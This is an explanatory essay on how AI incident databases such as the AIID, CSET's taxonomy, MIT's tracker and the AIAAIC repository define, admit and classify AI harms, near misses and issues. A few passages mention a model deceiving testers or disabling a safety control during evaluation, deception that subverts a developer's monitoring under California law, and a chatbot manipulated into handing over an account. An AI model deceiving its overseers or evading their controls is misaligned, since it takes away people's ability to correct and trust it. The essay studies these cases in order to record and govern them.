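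"Failure" is the most important word removed from the test, but the addition of "alleged" and "implicated" also changed it. Editors now have to establish only that a source alleges the harm, not that it happened. McGregor and colleagues write on the database's blog that most decisions depend on whether someone is alleging that an event meets the criteria. The AI must have played an important part in the harm, but it need not have caused it.

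The 2022 paper gives two reasons for the wording of its definitions. Governments were beginning to consider reporting laws and would need terms they could apply, and the definitions had to work for uncertain and incomplete reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the editors work mainly from news stories, legal allegations and company disclosures, which rarely describe how a system works internally. Even the developer may not know what happened if the logs are missing or a customer has modified the product.

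This favours harm over failure as a test, because an editor can record an alleged harm from a credible report that somebody suffered one, but can't call something a failure without knowing roughly what the system was supposed to do.

The Partnership on AI's internal disagreements point to another advantage of a test of harm, which is that people can submit a system they object to even if it works. McGregor doesn't offer this as a reason for the change. In 2018 Google announced a dataset and a competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition. A working group at the Partnership considered endorsing them but couldn't, because members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. Some of those members thought a working system was the problem, whereas a test of failure assumes that a system is fine if it works.

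### The checkpoint cameras

Two years after the launch, the database held more than 300 incidents, and a backlog of reports that did not qualify had built up in the review queue. At least nine of these reports were about Israeli security forces using face recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but none described a particular Palestinian whom the software had misidentified.

McGregor and colleagues saw two ways to treat these reports. The editors could wait for a known misidentification and then attach all nine reports to it, or they could hold that the system was already harming Palestinians by violating their rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But under the second approach, Palestinians might argue that the checkpoint's human operators would impose the same harms without the software, in which case the AI had made no difference and the event would not qualify as an incident.

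The two approaches differ on whether the software does harm when it goes wrong or when it works. McGregor and colleagues avoided choosing between them by creating a lower tier of "issues", where the editors could keep the reports while the question stayed open. They also saw that if governments start to punish companies for concealing incidents, a company could disclose a problem as an issue first and argue about its classification later.

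The blog post that introduced issues gives three news stories as examples of what is not an incident:

- Chinese developers had built an AI "prosecutor" that could press charges "with 97% accuracy". McGregor and colleagues called harm inevitable, but it hadn't happened yet.
- Deepfakes posed new risks to people looking for relationships online, but the story had no specific example.
- Researchers had found that slight changes to street signs could completely fool machine learning systems, but nobody had exploited the weakness.

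The AIID calls both stories issues, but they are very different kinds of evidence. In the street sign story, the algorithms had already failed in front of researchers, while the relationship story describes a general worry. Anyone who uses issues as early warnings has to separate the failures from the worries.

Issues also lack the numbered event records that incidents get, which give a date, a developer and a harmed party. Researchers who download and count the incidents will therefore miss the issues. Paeth and colleagues plan to align the issue category with what the OECD calls hazards.

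The checkpoints would also be a problem if someone did report every misidentification, because each new incident takes up an editor's time and creates more work for the people who investigate and classify it. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on file. They also had generative AI in mind. The number of incidents had risen from under 100 in November 2020 to just over 400 in December 2022, and they expected the curve to become vertical once companies released text and image generators widely.

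They proposed to number variants after the incident they repeat, so that AIID:72.3 would be the third variant of incident 72. A variant doesn't need an outside news report. They hoped ordinary users would contribute enough variants to form datasets of the inputs that lead to harm, which developers could use for testing.

Yampolskiy kept only the first failure of each kind. The AIID also keeps repeats, as variants under the first incident's number. A variant must also cause or nearly cause harm, so even a million harmless repetitions of a known failure would go unrecorded.

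Whether an event counts as a variant or a new incident depends partly on how much the editors know. Under the current rules, they should be reluctant to call an event a variant unless they can identify the system in both events. Editors might therefore record two similar crashes as one incident and a variant if reporters name the software, but as two incidents if they don't.

### Five questions for every submission

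The database has never had a fixed test for what counts as AI going wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page points out that aviation has clear definitions, while people have argued for decades about what AI even is. The editors therefore accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. The latest set comes from Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, which they dated 1 October 2026. Editors ask five questions about each candidate:

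1. Is there a specific event? A series of connected events will do, but a trend or a general risk won't.
2. Can they identify an AI system? They need not know the exact model.
3. Did the AI help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, to someone or something in particular?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, editors apply what lawyers call a but-for test, asking whether this specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If it would have, they exclude the event. For example, if a company collects data about its employees to train an AI and an ordinary failure of access controls exposes the data, the leak doesn't qualify because the AI did nothing to cause it.

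Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI, and Paeth and colleagues accept that it sometimes cannot be determined. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to wrongful fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. It is unclear exactly when the flawed parts of the algorithm entered the process, and it must be even harder to say which families officials would have accused without the algorithm.

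According to Incident 1677 in the AI Incident Database, xAI reportedly ran gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data centre, and they polluted the air and made a lot of noise. If "without the AI" means without xAI's plans to build AI, the case passes the test, because there would have been no data centre and no turbines. But if it means without anything an AI system did, the case fails, because the turbines would have polluted just as much while powering a data centre for online shopping.

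Atherton and McGregor's wording favours the second reading. They tell editors not to include an event merely because an AI company is involved. However, they define an AI system broadly enough to include mechanical components, and they let editors depart from the rules when applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. The pollution harms the people who live nearby, but no AI failed, and it is hard to name anything an AI did.

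### Near harm needs outside help

Paeth and colleagues give Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, as their example of near harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's definition of near harm, the system must help to create a chain of events that could readily have led to harm, and something outside the system must break the chain.

They give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which counts as near harm. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually isn't near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked.

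This rule has a sensible basis, because a machine that stops itself has arguably worked, and if every successful safeguard counted, every refusal by a chatbot's content filter might become an incident. But the rule discards information that aviation keeps, since a cockpit fire counts there even if the crew puts it out. The robot's automatic shutdown may have been its last defence. If such shutdowns went from one a year to one a week, the robot's owners would want to know, but under this rule the database would record none of them.

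The rule also makes it hard to compare designs. Suppose two manufacturers sell equally erratic robots, but only one adds an automatic shutdown. The robots without it will cause near harms and injuries, while the others will mostly stay out of the database. Readers could learn that one product is more dangerous to work beside, but not that both have the same fault.

A chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine is a borderline case. According to Atherton and McGregor, a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error. So there is no near harm if the user ignores the answer, but there probably is if a pharmacist intervenes after the user has counted out the pills. Near harms need a public source just as injuries do, though, and few newspapers will report an overdose that was prevented.

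Even informed readers can overlook the near-miss category. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) describes the AIID as an effort to track "realized harm", but in the next sentence counts more than 1,200 incidents of "harm or near misses".

### What the editors leave out

Atherton and McGregor list the kinds of material that editors should presume fall outside the incident collection. Forecasts and thought experiments are on the list because they describe no event. Benchmark failures, model errors and invented facts don't count if they stay inside testing or private drafts. Neither do demonstrations of a security weakness that no one has exploited. The list also covers general criticism of a product, routine downtime, statistics that nobody can trace to particular events, and stories in which AI is only a label. An editor can override the presumption if a source describes a concrete event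 that passes the tests of cause and harm.

Some of their rulings show how the test of harm works in practice.

| Event | Usual ruling |
|---|---|
| A lawyer files a document containing citations that an AI invented | Incident |
| A lawyer catches the invented citations in a private draft | Issue or product error |
| Someone manipulates a support chatbot into handing over control of an account | Incident |
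| Researchers show that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack | Issue |
| A bank employee stops a victim from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer | Near harm, so an incident |
| Thousands of people cannot reach a chatbot for a while | Outside the database |

The software may have made the same mistake for both lawyers, and the only difference is that one of them checked. A rise in this kind of incident could mean that chatbots are inventing more citations or that lawyers have become lazier about checking them.

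The harm can be small. An unjustified account suspension, brief damage to someone's reputation, or a court filing that someone later corrects may qualify. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm, so a chatbot outage that affects thousands of people does not qualify unless it causes something worse than annoyance, such as an interruption to emergency care.

The threshold for harm is meant to admit more than severe injuries without admitting every software defect. An editor should therefore ask whether the event had a documented adverse consequence that matters "beyond the bare fact of malfunction". The 2016 timeline, by contrast, included malfunctions whether or not they had consequences.

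The exclusion of testing matters most for severe risks. A company might find during an evaluation that its model had deceived the testers or worked out how to disable a safety control. If the effects stayed inside the laboratory, this would ordinarily count as a model error during testing, and so at most as an issue, while a misfiled legal brief would be recorded as an incident with its own number.

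### Working systems that do harm

Unlike Yampolskiy's rules, the AIID's test excludes failures that hurt nobody, such as a lost game of Go, and includes harm from systems that work properly. When a scammer clones a voice to rob someone, the tool may be working exactly as its makers designed it, but Atherton and McGregor still count the theft as an incident. Yampolskiy's timeline would have excluded it, both because nothing failed and because the scammer acted deliberately.

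The only part that both collections want is failures that also do harm.

Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors may find it useful to distinguish misuse, failure and security, but stress that the three can overlap. McGregor used "failure" to define the whole collection in 2020, whereas it is now an optional description of some of the contents.

A system can also enter the database without failing or being deliberately misused. Incident 348 concerns claims that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. The algorithm may have been working as intended by finding videos that people would watch. Paeth and colleagues admit that it's unclear whether this directly harmed any individual viewer, but they include the incident because they think polarising political debate can harm a society. They also note that cases "without technical failings"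 fit badly into a taxonomy built to explain technical causes.

Some researchers prefer the term "AI accidents", which Paeth and colleagues point out would nominally exclude deliberate harm. Others have proposed collecting "algorithmic troubles", meaning events in which an algorithm provokes anxiety or concern about how it works. That definition would include the checkpoint cameras even before any misidentification.

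Including misuse was a good decision, because a person who loses their savings to a cloned voice is harmed even if the cloning software worked reliably. But the total now reflects both how reliable AI systems are and what their users intend. Williams and Yampolskiy found malice in few of the early incidents, but by 2026, as McGregor notes, the *Guardian* was drawing on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". If fraudsters account for much of the growth in incidents, that growth is weak evidence that AI systems are failing more often.

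### The case for a looser rule

Several researchers and lawmakers would count events in which nobody has been hurt yet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm". Nearly any serious failure could have caused harm, so this definition would include much that the AIID leaves out, including the robot that stopped itself.

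Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They warn that without one, nobody may be systematically collecting the data that would reveal hazardous conditions. They list the question of where to draw the line among the field's open problems.

California's law SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Most of the categories involve actual injury or harm, but one covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Deception that an evaluation was designed to draw out doesn't count. New York at first planned to tie its law to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but then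 adopted California's definition. The European Union's AI Act still defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has happened.

Under the AIID's rules, a model deceiving its developer in this way would be an incident only if the deception caused harm, or if something outside the system prevented harm just in time. Otherwise it would be an issue, like the article about online relationships.

According to McGregor, the test of harm also discourages the best-informed people from contributing. In his 2026 essay he calls cataloguing incidents "a harm-centered activity" and points out that people who sue for damages must establish a harm. A company that documents how its AI hurt someone may therefore be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other cases awaited the outcome. McGregor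 admits that companies and governments have not built their own databases and shared the contents as he had hoped.

Companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models. These are more or less records of failures, so AI companies may already hold, in pieces on their private servers, something like the catalogue Yampolskiy wanted. The public database, by contrast, depends on what journalists and courts find out about harm.

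Governments face a similar difficulty. McGregor thinks they could start by collecting AI security incidents, because they have decades of practice with software vulnerabilities and the politics are easier. Collecting records of harm could increase the liabilities of powerful companies, so those companies have strong reasons to resist it. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms including hazards, failure modes, accidents and catastrophes, and create a route to federal reporting. McGregor expects the thresholds to be hard to agree on.

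He does not propose that the AIID itself abandon the test of harm, and there are good practical reasons to keep it. Harmless failures are far more common than harmful ones, and two editors could write up only a tiny fraction of them. The ones that reached the news would mostly be funny or embarrassing, so the collection would depend even more on reporters' tastes than it does now. A different label would not remove the legal risk either, because plaintiffs' lawyers could also use bug reports.

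A smaller change would be to separate the issues in which a system actually failed, even in a test, from those that describe general worries. The editors could give each failure a number and a date. Researchers could then count and cite the street sign experiment, and the definition of an incident could stay as it is.

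## Sorting incidents by harm or by technical cause

The AIID's editors decide which events to record but leave most of the sorting to outsiders, an arrangement McGregor borrowed from CVE. A lawyer interested in discrimination and an engineer interested in faulty sensors can therefore each apply their own categories to the same incident. The database's *List of taxonomies* currently has three, from CSET, from Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor, and from a group at MIT. Contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies.

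The AI Incident Database accepts only some taxonomies. Under its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), contributors should document how they developed their categories, define them clearly enough to settle disputes, and avoid blaming anyone involved in an incident. Ideally, they will also have classified every incident their scheme applies to and will keep classifying new ones.

People have struggled to classify all the incidents by hand. In 2024, when the database held more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET's labels and 188 with Pittaras and McGregor's. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's labels cover 1,600 incidents because a language model reads the reports.

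### CSET's four conditions for AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out CSET's scheme, which they designed to work with any database. A case of AI harm needs four things:

1. an entity, which can be a person, a place or a thing
2. a harm that the entity suffered or could reasonably have suffered
3. a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of a system
4. an AI system, rather than some other technology

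The AIID includes a 2017 case in which a driverless metro train crashed into a wall in Delhi because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI's behaviour didn't lead to the crash, so the case fails the third condition. The AIID also includes the case of a formula for estimating kidney function, used by hospitals for decades, that underestimated the risk to Black patients. That case fails the fourth condition because CSET does not count fixed formulas as AI when it classifies the AIID's incidents.

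Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, like a broken arm or a damaged car, so a third party can check whether it happened. People usually can't observe intangible harm directly. Someone may notice a child crying after watching a violent video on YouTube, but the video could also harm a child who doesn't cry, and the harm is hard to verify afterwards. The AIID's first incident, about YouTube Kids, involves intangible harm.

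CSET's annotators, who assign the labels, agreed most consistently about deaths and less consistently about intangible harm. One difficult case was a Scottish football club's automatic camera, which kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the game. The incident could count as harm if it distressed the fans or the referee, or it could count only as a disappointment.

The scheme also separates harm that happened from harm that may happen. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light because it can't recognise the light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a "harm event". If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is neither, but CSET still records a "harm issue" because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later.

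CSET's "harm issue" is broader than the AIID's "issue" because it includes near misses. It also includes faults that developers find in testing, so CSET's scheme can cover harmless failures. Few of these are classified, though, because annotators can classify only what the AIID's editors have accepted.

CSET's overall label for intangible harm does not separate harm that occurred from harm that might have occurred. Hoffmann and Frase found that this distinction was less clear for intangible harm and that news reports often lacked the detail needed to make it. The standard is stricter for one narrower field, where annotators should record discrimination only if there is clear evidence that it occurred, according to the field list on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

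### What CSET's annotators found

In 2021, CSET tried a first version of its taxonomy on 100 incidents, probably most of the AI Incident Database at the time. The results are on the database's *CSETv0* page.

| Question | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Did harm happen? | Harm caused 41, near miss 15, unclear 44 |
| How severe was it? | Negligible 46, minor 19, moderate 12, severe 6, unclear 16 |
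| What kind of failure was it? | Specification 45, robustness 35, assurance 16, unknown 22 |

The 44 unclear cases are a surprisingly large share for a database of harms. But the early AIID drew partly on personal lists of failures, and even under its later test of alleged harm, some events could qualify yet leave an annotator unsure.

The severity figures do not measure actual harm either. Under CSET's definitions, "severe" could mean that a small number of people died or almost died, so a deadly crash and a near miss could get the same rating.

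The third question has since disappeared. A specification failure meant a system's behaviour didn't match what its designers or operators really wanted. A robustness failure meant something in the environment or the input made the system unsafe, and an assurance failure meant people could not adequately monitor or control it. One incident could have several of these causes.

Annotators left the cause unknown in only 22 cases, but couldn't tell whether harm had happened in 44. This is some evidence against the view that harm is easier to establish from news reports than the cause of a failure. However, the three causes were very broad. Almost any disappointing behaviour fails to match what somebody wanted, so it could be labelled "specification", and an engineer couldn't learn from that label what to fix.

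The second version has no field for the type of failure. It has a field for the technical methods the system used, but annotators are told that they will probably lack this information and should then enter "unclear". Two people classify each incident independently. They answer eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could move physical objects and whether the event was a test. They then consider the harm, the AI, the link between the two and the harmed entity separately before making an overall judgement. Paeth and colleagues report that splitting the judgement this way reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it.

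CSET applied this version to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page compares all the annotated incidents with those that meet the four conditions in CSET's definition of harm. The full set includes 16 incidents in law enforcement and 15 in education, but 14 of the law enforcement incidents meet the conditions and only six of the education incidents do. A researcher who ranked sectors by their number of incidents would therefore reach different conclusions depending on whose definition of harm they used.

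### Inferring causes from press reports

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is the main one that still sorts incidents by why the system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced it while CSET was working on the second version of its own taxonomy. The paper criticises an earlier chronological list of AI failures, almost certainly Yampolskiy's, for having fewer than 20 entries and not analysing the individual cases.

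They accept that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident. Their method starts from what reporters nearly always mention, which is what the system was for, and works towards the cause:

1. The annotator identifies the system's goal from the reports, such as translation or face recognition.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and notes which technologies those systems used.
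3. With the help of these cases and expert knowledge, the annotator infers which technologies the new system probably used.
4. The annotator adds earlier incidents that involved those technologies, and infers the likely technical failures.

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate this with incident 72, the mistranslated "good morning". The reports make it obvious that the system's goal was translation, but they don't explain how the software worked. The annotator therefore has to rely on similar incidents and on what experts know about how engineers build translation systems and where these systems go wrong.

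Annotators grade each label "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if they think it is probably right. They also attach the passages that support the label and can explain their reasoning, so that someone with better information can later upgrade or remove the label.

In the first batch of 41 incidents, about an eighth of the database, annotators marked 51% of the labels as only "potential". The average incident had 1.2 goals, 2.4 technologies and 3.8 technical failures. The number of failures may be high because AI incidents usually have several causes, or because annotators who couldn't tell which cause was right listed all the plausible ones.

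Later counts on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page fit the idea that annotators are less certain about details that reporters are less likely to mention. Annotators labelled autonomous driving a known goal in 37 incidents, and they labelled no goal "potential" in more than one. But they were almost certain that the systems used convolutional neural networks, a common technology for recognising images, in 47 incidents and thought it only probable in another 39.

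This method's labels are not independent of one another. Suppose an annotator guesses that one translation error came from a lack of training data. The next person to classify a translation error will find that guess among the similar cases and may well repeat it. Ten incidents with the same potential cause could then represent ten separate findings or one guess copied nine times. The grades and passages help readers notice copied guesses, but a simple count of causes would hide them.

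The most common known failure is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. It means roughly that a system did badly on cases unlike those it had learned from. This label is more specific than CSET's "specification", but it doesn't show which cases were missing or why nobody noticed. Other common labels, such as "lack of transparency" and "misinformation generation hazard", describe a weakness or a danger more than a mechanism.

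GMF is also of little use when the technology works and a person misuses it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of 499 incidents, found that problems with how people used the systems caused most of them, and that the incidents usually harmed people other than the users. For these cases, asking who used the system and what they were trying to do would be more useful. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* takes this broader approach to causes, listing AI failure as one of six mechanisms alongside misuse, cyberattacks and systems designed to do harm.

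Collecting more articles would not supply the missing technical detail. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used 9,705 articles about AI incidents to build a taxonomy that connects failures with measures against them. That many articles can show which kinds of failure journalists describe and how organisations respond, but even a thousand articles about a chatbot's mistake can all omit how the developer trained the chatbot.

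### MIT's tracker and its severity scale

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents. The tool has since become the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The model first summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns the incident to categories of risk. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm using only a structured list of the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes. The model also writes a short justification for each decision.

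The risk categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that other researchers have described. One set records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's deployment. Another sorts risks into seven domains with subdomains. In an early count on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the largest domain was "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" with 270 incidents, followed by discrimination and toxicity with 200 and malicious actors with 157.

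The model can assign only one domain to each incident, so the 270 does not include all the failures. When image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas, for example, a failure of the software caused the discrimination. If the model files such a case under discrimination, anyone searching the failures domain will miss it.

Mylius added the severity scale because these domains describe risks and provide no way to record harms such as deaths or financial losses. He took its original ten types of harm from CSET's work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13, having added psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation. The scale at first ran from 0 to 10. It changed to five levels in June 2025 to make the ratings more consistent, according to the update note *Incident Tracker* (2025).

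The research group MIT FutureTech surveyed experts about future risks and gave them a detailed version of the five levels. These are the thresholds for two types of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Less than $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
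| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The scale has to be coarse to cover everything from a bruise to human extinction. A crash that kills one person gets the same rating as one that kills 99, and level 4 covers an enormous range of disasters. The thresholds help separate ordinary accidents from catastrophes, but someone studying road deaths would need the actual death counts.

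The tracker's ratings also exclude harm that nearly happened. The lowest rating, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so a narrowly avoided major disaster could be rated negligible for physical harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, met this problem when they applied a five-level scale to ten incidents. A security flaw in a platform for AI agents scored only 2 or 3 for the harm it had done, although attackers could have used it to do harm at level 4 or 5. They needed a separate test for near misses to identify this potential harm.

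They had a different problem with psychological harm. Their case about the effects of chatbots on users' mental health reached level 3 in several categories, but the descriptions did not fit distress or emotional dependence well, and there was no rule for combining the scores. MIT's new category for psychological harm may help with the poor fit. But its tracker rates incidents individually, so it still leaves out harms that build up across many events.

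Mylius did not claim that a severity level means the same thing in every category, so a level 3 privacy breach may be less serious than a level 3 physical harm. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative lets users sort incidents by their highest severity score, which makes it easy to treat the levels as equivalent.

It is also unclear how far anyone can rate severity reliably from these reports. In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research rated ten incidents under the same instructions as the model. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a measure called quadratic weighted kappa, which one can write as

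κ = 1 − *D*/*E*

where *D* is the average squared gap between their scores and *E* is the average squared gap to expect by chance. Their squared gaps were therefore still 69% as large as chance would produce. Kappa can be low even when two people mostly give the same score, if nearly all the scores are alike. That may have happened here, since few incidents do serious harm in all ten of the categories that the pilot used. Even so, 0.31 is weak support for comparing incidents that are one level apart.

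Several of the eight language models in the pilot matched the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had initially matched each other. This suggests that the model is not the main obstacle. When two careful readers of the same article disagree about how much harm occurred, a better model can apply one interpretation more consistently, but it can't supply facts the reporter left out.

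### One fatal crash under all three schemes

Going by the published definitions, an annotator would probably sort the Uber car's fatal collision with a pedestrian in 2018 as follows.

| Scheme | Likely labels | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm event; one death; an identifiable victim; a direct link to an AI system | In which sectors has AI killed or injured people? |
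| GMF | Known goal: autonomous driving. Known technology: visual object detection. Potential failure: generalization failure | Which technical faults recur in self-driving cars? |
| MIT | AI system safety, failures, and limitations; caused by AI; unintentional; physical harm at level 3 | Which kinds of risk have led to the most severe harm? |

If the pedestrian had jumped out of the way, CSET's label would have been a near miss, and MIT's rating for physical harm would have been 1 instead of 3. The GMF labels would not have changed, because the car would have had the same purpose, technology and fault. GMF is therefore the best of the three for finding failures that could become more serious in other circumstances. But it covers fewer incidents than MIT's tracker, and it can't include failures that the AIID's editors reject.

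The potential failure is the least certain entry in the table. Hoffmann and Frase write that the car's AI struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the woman too late, which suggests a gap in what it had learned. In Scott and Yampolskiy's account, the software dismissed her as a false alarm, which suggests that engineers had accepted more danger in return for a smoother ride. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies.

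To decide between them, an investigator would need the car's logs, its training data and the engineers' reasons for their settings, which news reports rarely contain. Hoffmann and Frase also warn that the AIID probably favours newsworthy harms and under-represents incidents before deployment. In March 2023, more than 99% of its reports were in English, so a similar crash elsewhere might never have reached an annotator.

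A researcher also couldn't normally learn from a news report how often the same software had failed to recognise someone who then got out of the way. Uber might have been able to work that out from its test records. Without that number, a researcher can't tell whether the crash was the first sign of the fault or only the first time the fault killed someone.

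## The AIAAIC repository and its record of controversies

Charlie Pownall began collecting examples of AI problems in June 2019, more than a year before the AIID opened to the public. The collection was at first a private, professional project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. He later made it public, and AIAAIC now stands for "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies".

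A company's reputation can suffer even if its software doesn't fail or injure anyone, because people may object when they learn what the software does. Anyone tracking reputational risk therefore has to record objections as well as failures and harms, and the repository still records all three.

The AIAAIC repository had more than 700 entries by August 2021, according to Influence's *Getting to grips with AI black boxes* (2021), an article for public relations professionals. Some people were using it to prepare crisis plans. By then, AIAAIC was also campaigning for everyone to know when an algorithm is assessing or nudging them, and to understand how it works.

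Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023), in *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, reported almost 1,200 entries in the repository in November 2023, when the AIID had 583 incidents and 215 issues. Eight months later, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, reported more than 1,500.

Pownall was still managing editor in 2025, helped by volunteers. The project is a privately funded non-profit. AIAAIC told Rodrigues and colleagues that it aims to provide impartial data and let people draw their own conclusions. Readers should know that it also campaigns for transparency, though an organisation can do that and still keep accurate records.

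### Four kinds of entry

Rodrigues and colleagues give the definitions that AIAAIC was using in November 2023.

| Entry type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System | A technology programme, project or product, and its governance |
| Incident | A sudden event that becomes public and either is, or can lead to, a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| Issue | Public concerns about a system's nature or possible effects, without evidence of a public incident or recognised harm |
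| Data | A dataset that someone has shown to be inaccurate, biased or too intrusive, for example, or that has led to issues or incidents |

"Controversy" is in the repository's name but is not one of the types.

The definition of an incident does not require a failure or an injured person. The loss or crisis could affect only the company that made the product. If a firm withdrew a chatbot because customers ridiculed its output, the withdrawal would be a disruption and could qualify as an incident.

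AIAAIC and the AIID define "issue" differently. In the AIID, an issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected, while AIAAIC requires only that people have publicly raised concerns. The two definitions overlap in practice, since Atherton and McGregor tell people submitting reports to the AIID to choose "issue" for a hazard or a concern.

The repository can list a system or dataset without any event. The data journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine, whom beSpacific quotes, gives the examples of the language model GPT-4 and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a dataset of face photographs. If the repository has an entry for GPT-4 and also lists ten incidents involving it, there are eleven entries for ten events, so the repository's total is not a count of things that went wrong.

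### How an entry gets in

AIAAIC finds candidate entries through Google Alerts, news feeds, newsletters and a public form. Editors then assess, classify and summarise each one, and the managing editor must approve it before publication. AIAAIC holds doubtful cases on a separate page.

In 2023 an entry also needed coverage by trusted mainstream media, such as Reuters or the *Financial Times*. Coverage in the technical press alone was not enough. This test would exclude a serious flaw that only specialists had written about, however thoroughly. AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form also invites links to research, investigations and audits, so AIAAIC may have relaxed the test since 2023.

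According to the form, AIAAIC is particularly interested in cases with "demonstrable harm" and cases where a system's "actual or perceived opacity" seems to have contributed to a controversy or backlash. The word "perceived" makes the second category very broad. A company could publish a full account of how its software works, and the case could still qualify if critics believed the company was hiding something.

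The managing editor also assesses complaints about entries, so anyone who thinks an entry is unfair has to appeal to the person who approved it. AIAAIC does publish the decisions.

### Objections to systems that work

The AIID's editors left open whether the face recognition cameras at Palestinian checkpoints do harm when they work. Under AIAAIC's definitions, an editor could file the cameras as an issue as soon as people objected publicly, and let readers decide whether they do harm.

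After Apple launched a credit card in 2019, a male tech entrepreneur reportedly received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although her credit score was higher. Saïd Business School includes this among its cases of AI damaging a company's reputation. Another 14% of its cases concern decisions that nobody explained, such as those on loans, insurance prices and university places.

An editor would need to know whether the software had misjudged the wife before adding the credit card case to a timeline of failures. The AIID's standard is easier to meet, since someone would only need to allege that she was harmed. AIAAIC could include the case simply because the decision looked unfair, customers couldn't find out how the software had made it, and the press covered the backlash.

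Scott and Yampolskiy stretched the word "failure" to cover Chinese censorship software, even though it did what its operators wanted. Under its broader rule, AIAAIC could record the same software as a controversial system without claiming that it had malfunctioned.

In 2022 Rodrigues and colleagues found 361 uses of the privacy label in the repository, 307 of accuracy and reliability, 206 of bias and discrimination, and 178 of safety. The accuracy and reliability label is the closest to failure in Leveson's sense, but the privacy label was more common, and software can invade people's privacy by working well.

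### Nine types of harm

By 2023 AIAAIC's categories were making the repository hard to manage, partly because generative AI was producing new kinds of harm. That June, more than 25 volunteers began work on replacing them. The volunteers surveyed about 50 users by email, reviewed earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, and asked outside experts for comments. They met at least once every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus.

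Abercrombie and colleagues defined harm as any damage, including physical and mental damage, that third parties suffer because someone has used AI, an algorithm or automation. Their classification divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms.

| Type of harm | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Identity theft, loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury, property damage |
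| Psychological | 11 | Addiction, radicalisation |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation, loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Lost earnings, monopolisation |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination, loss of privacy |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses, stereotyping |
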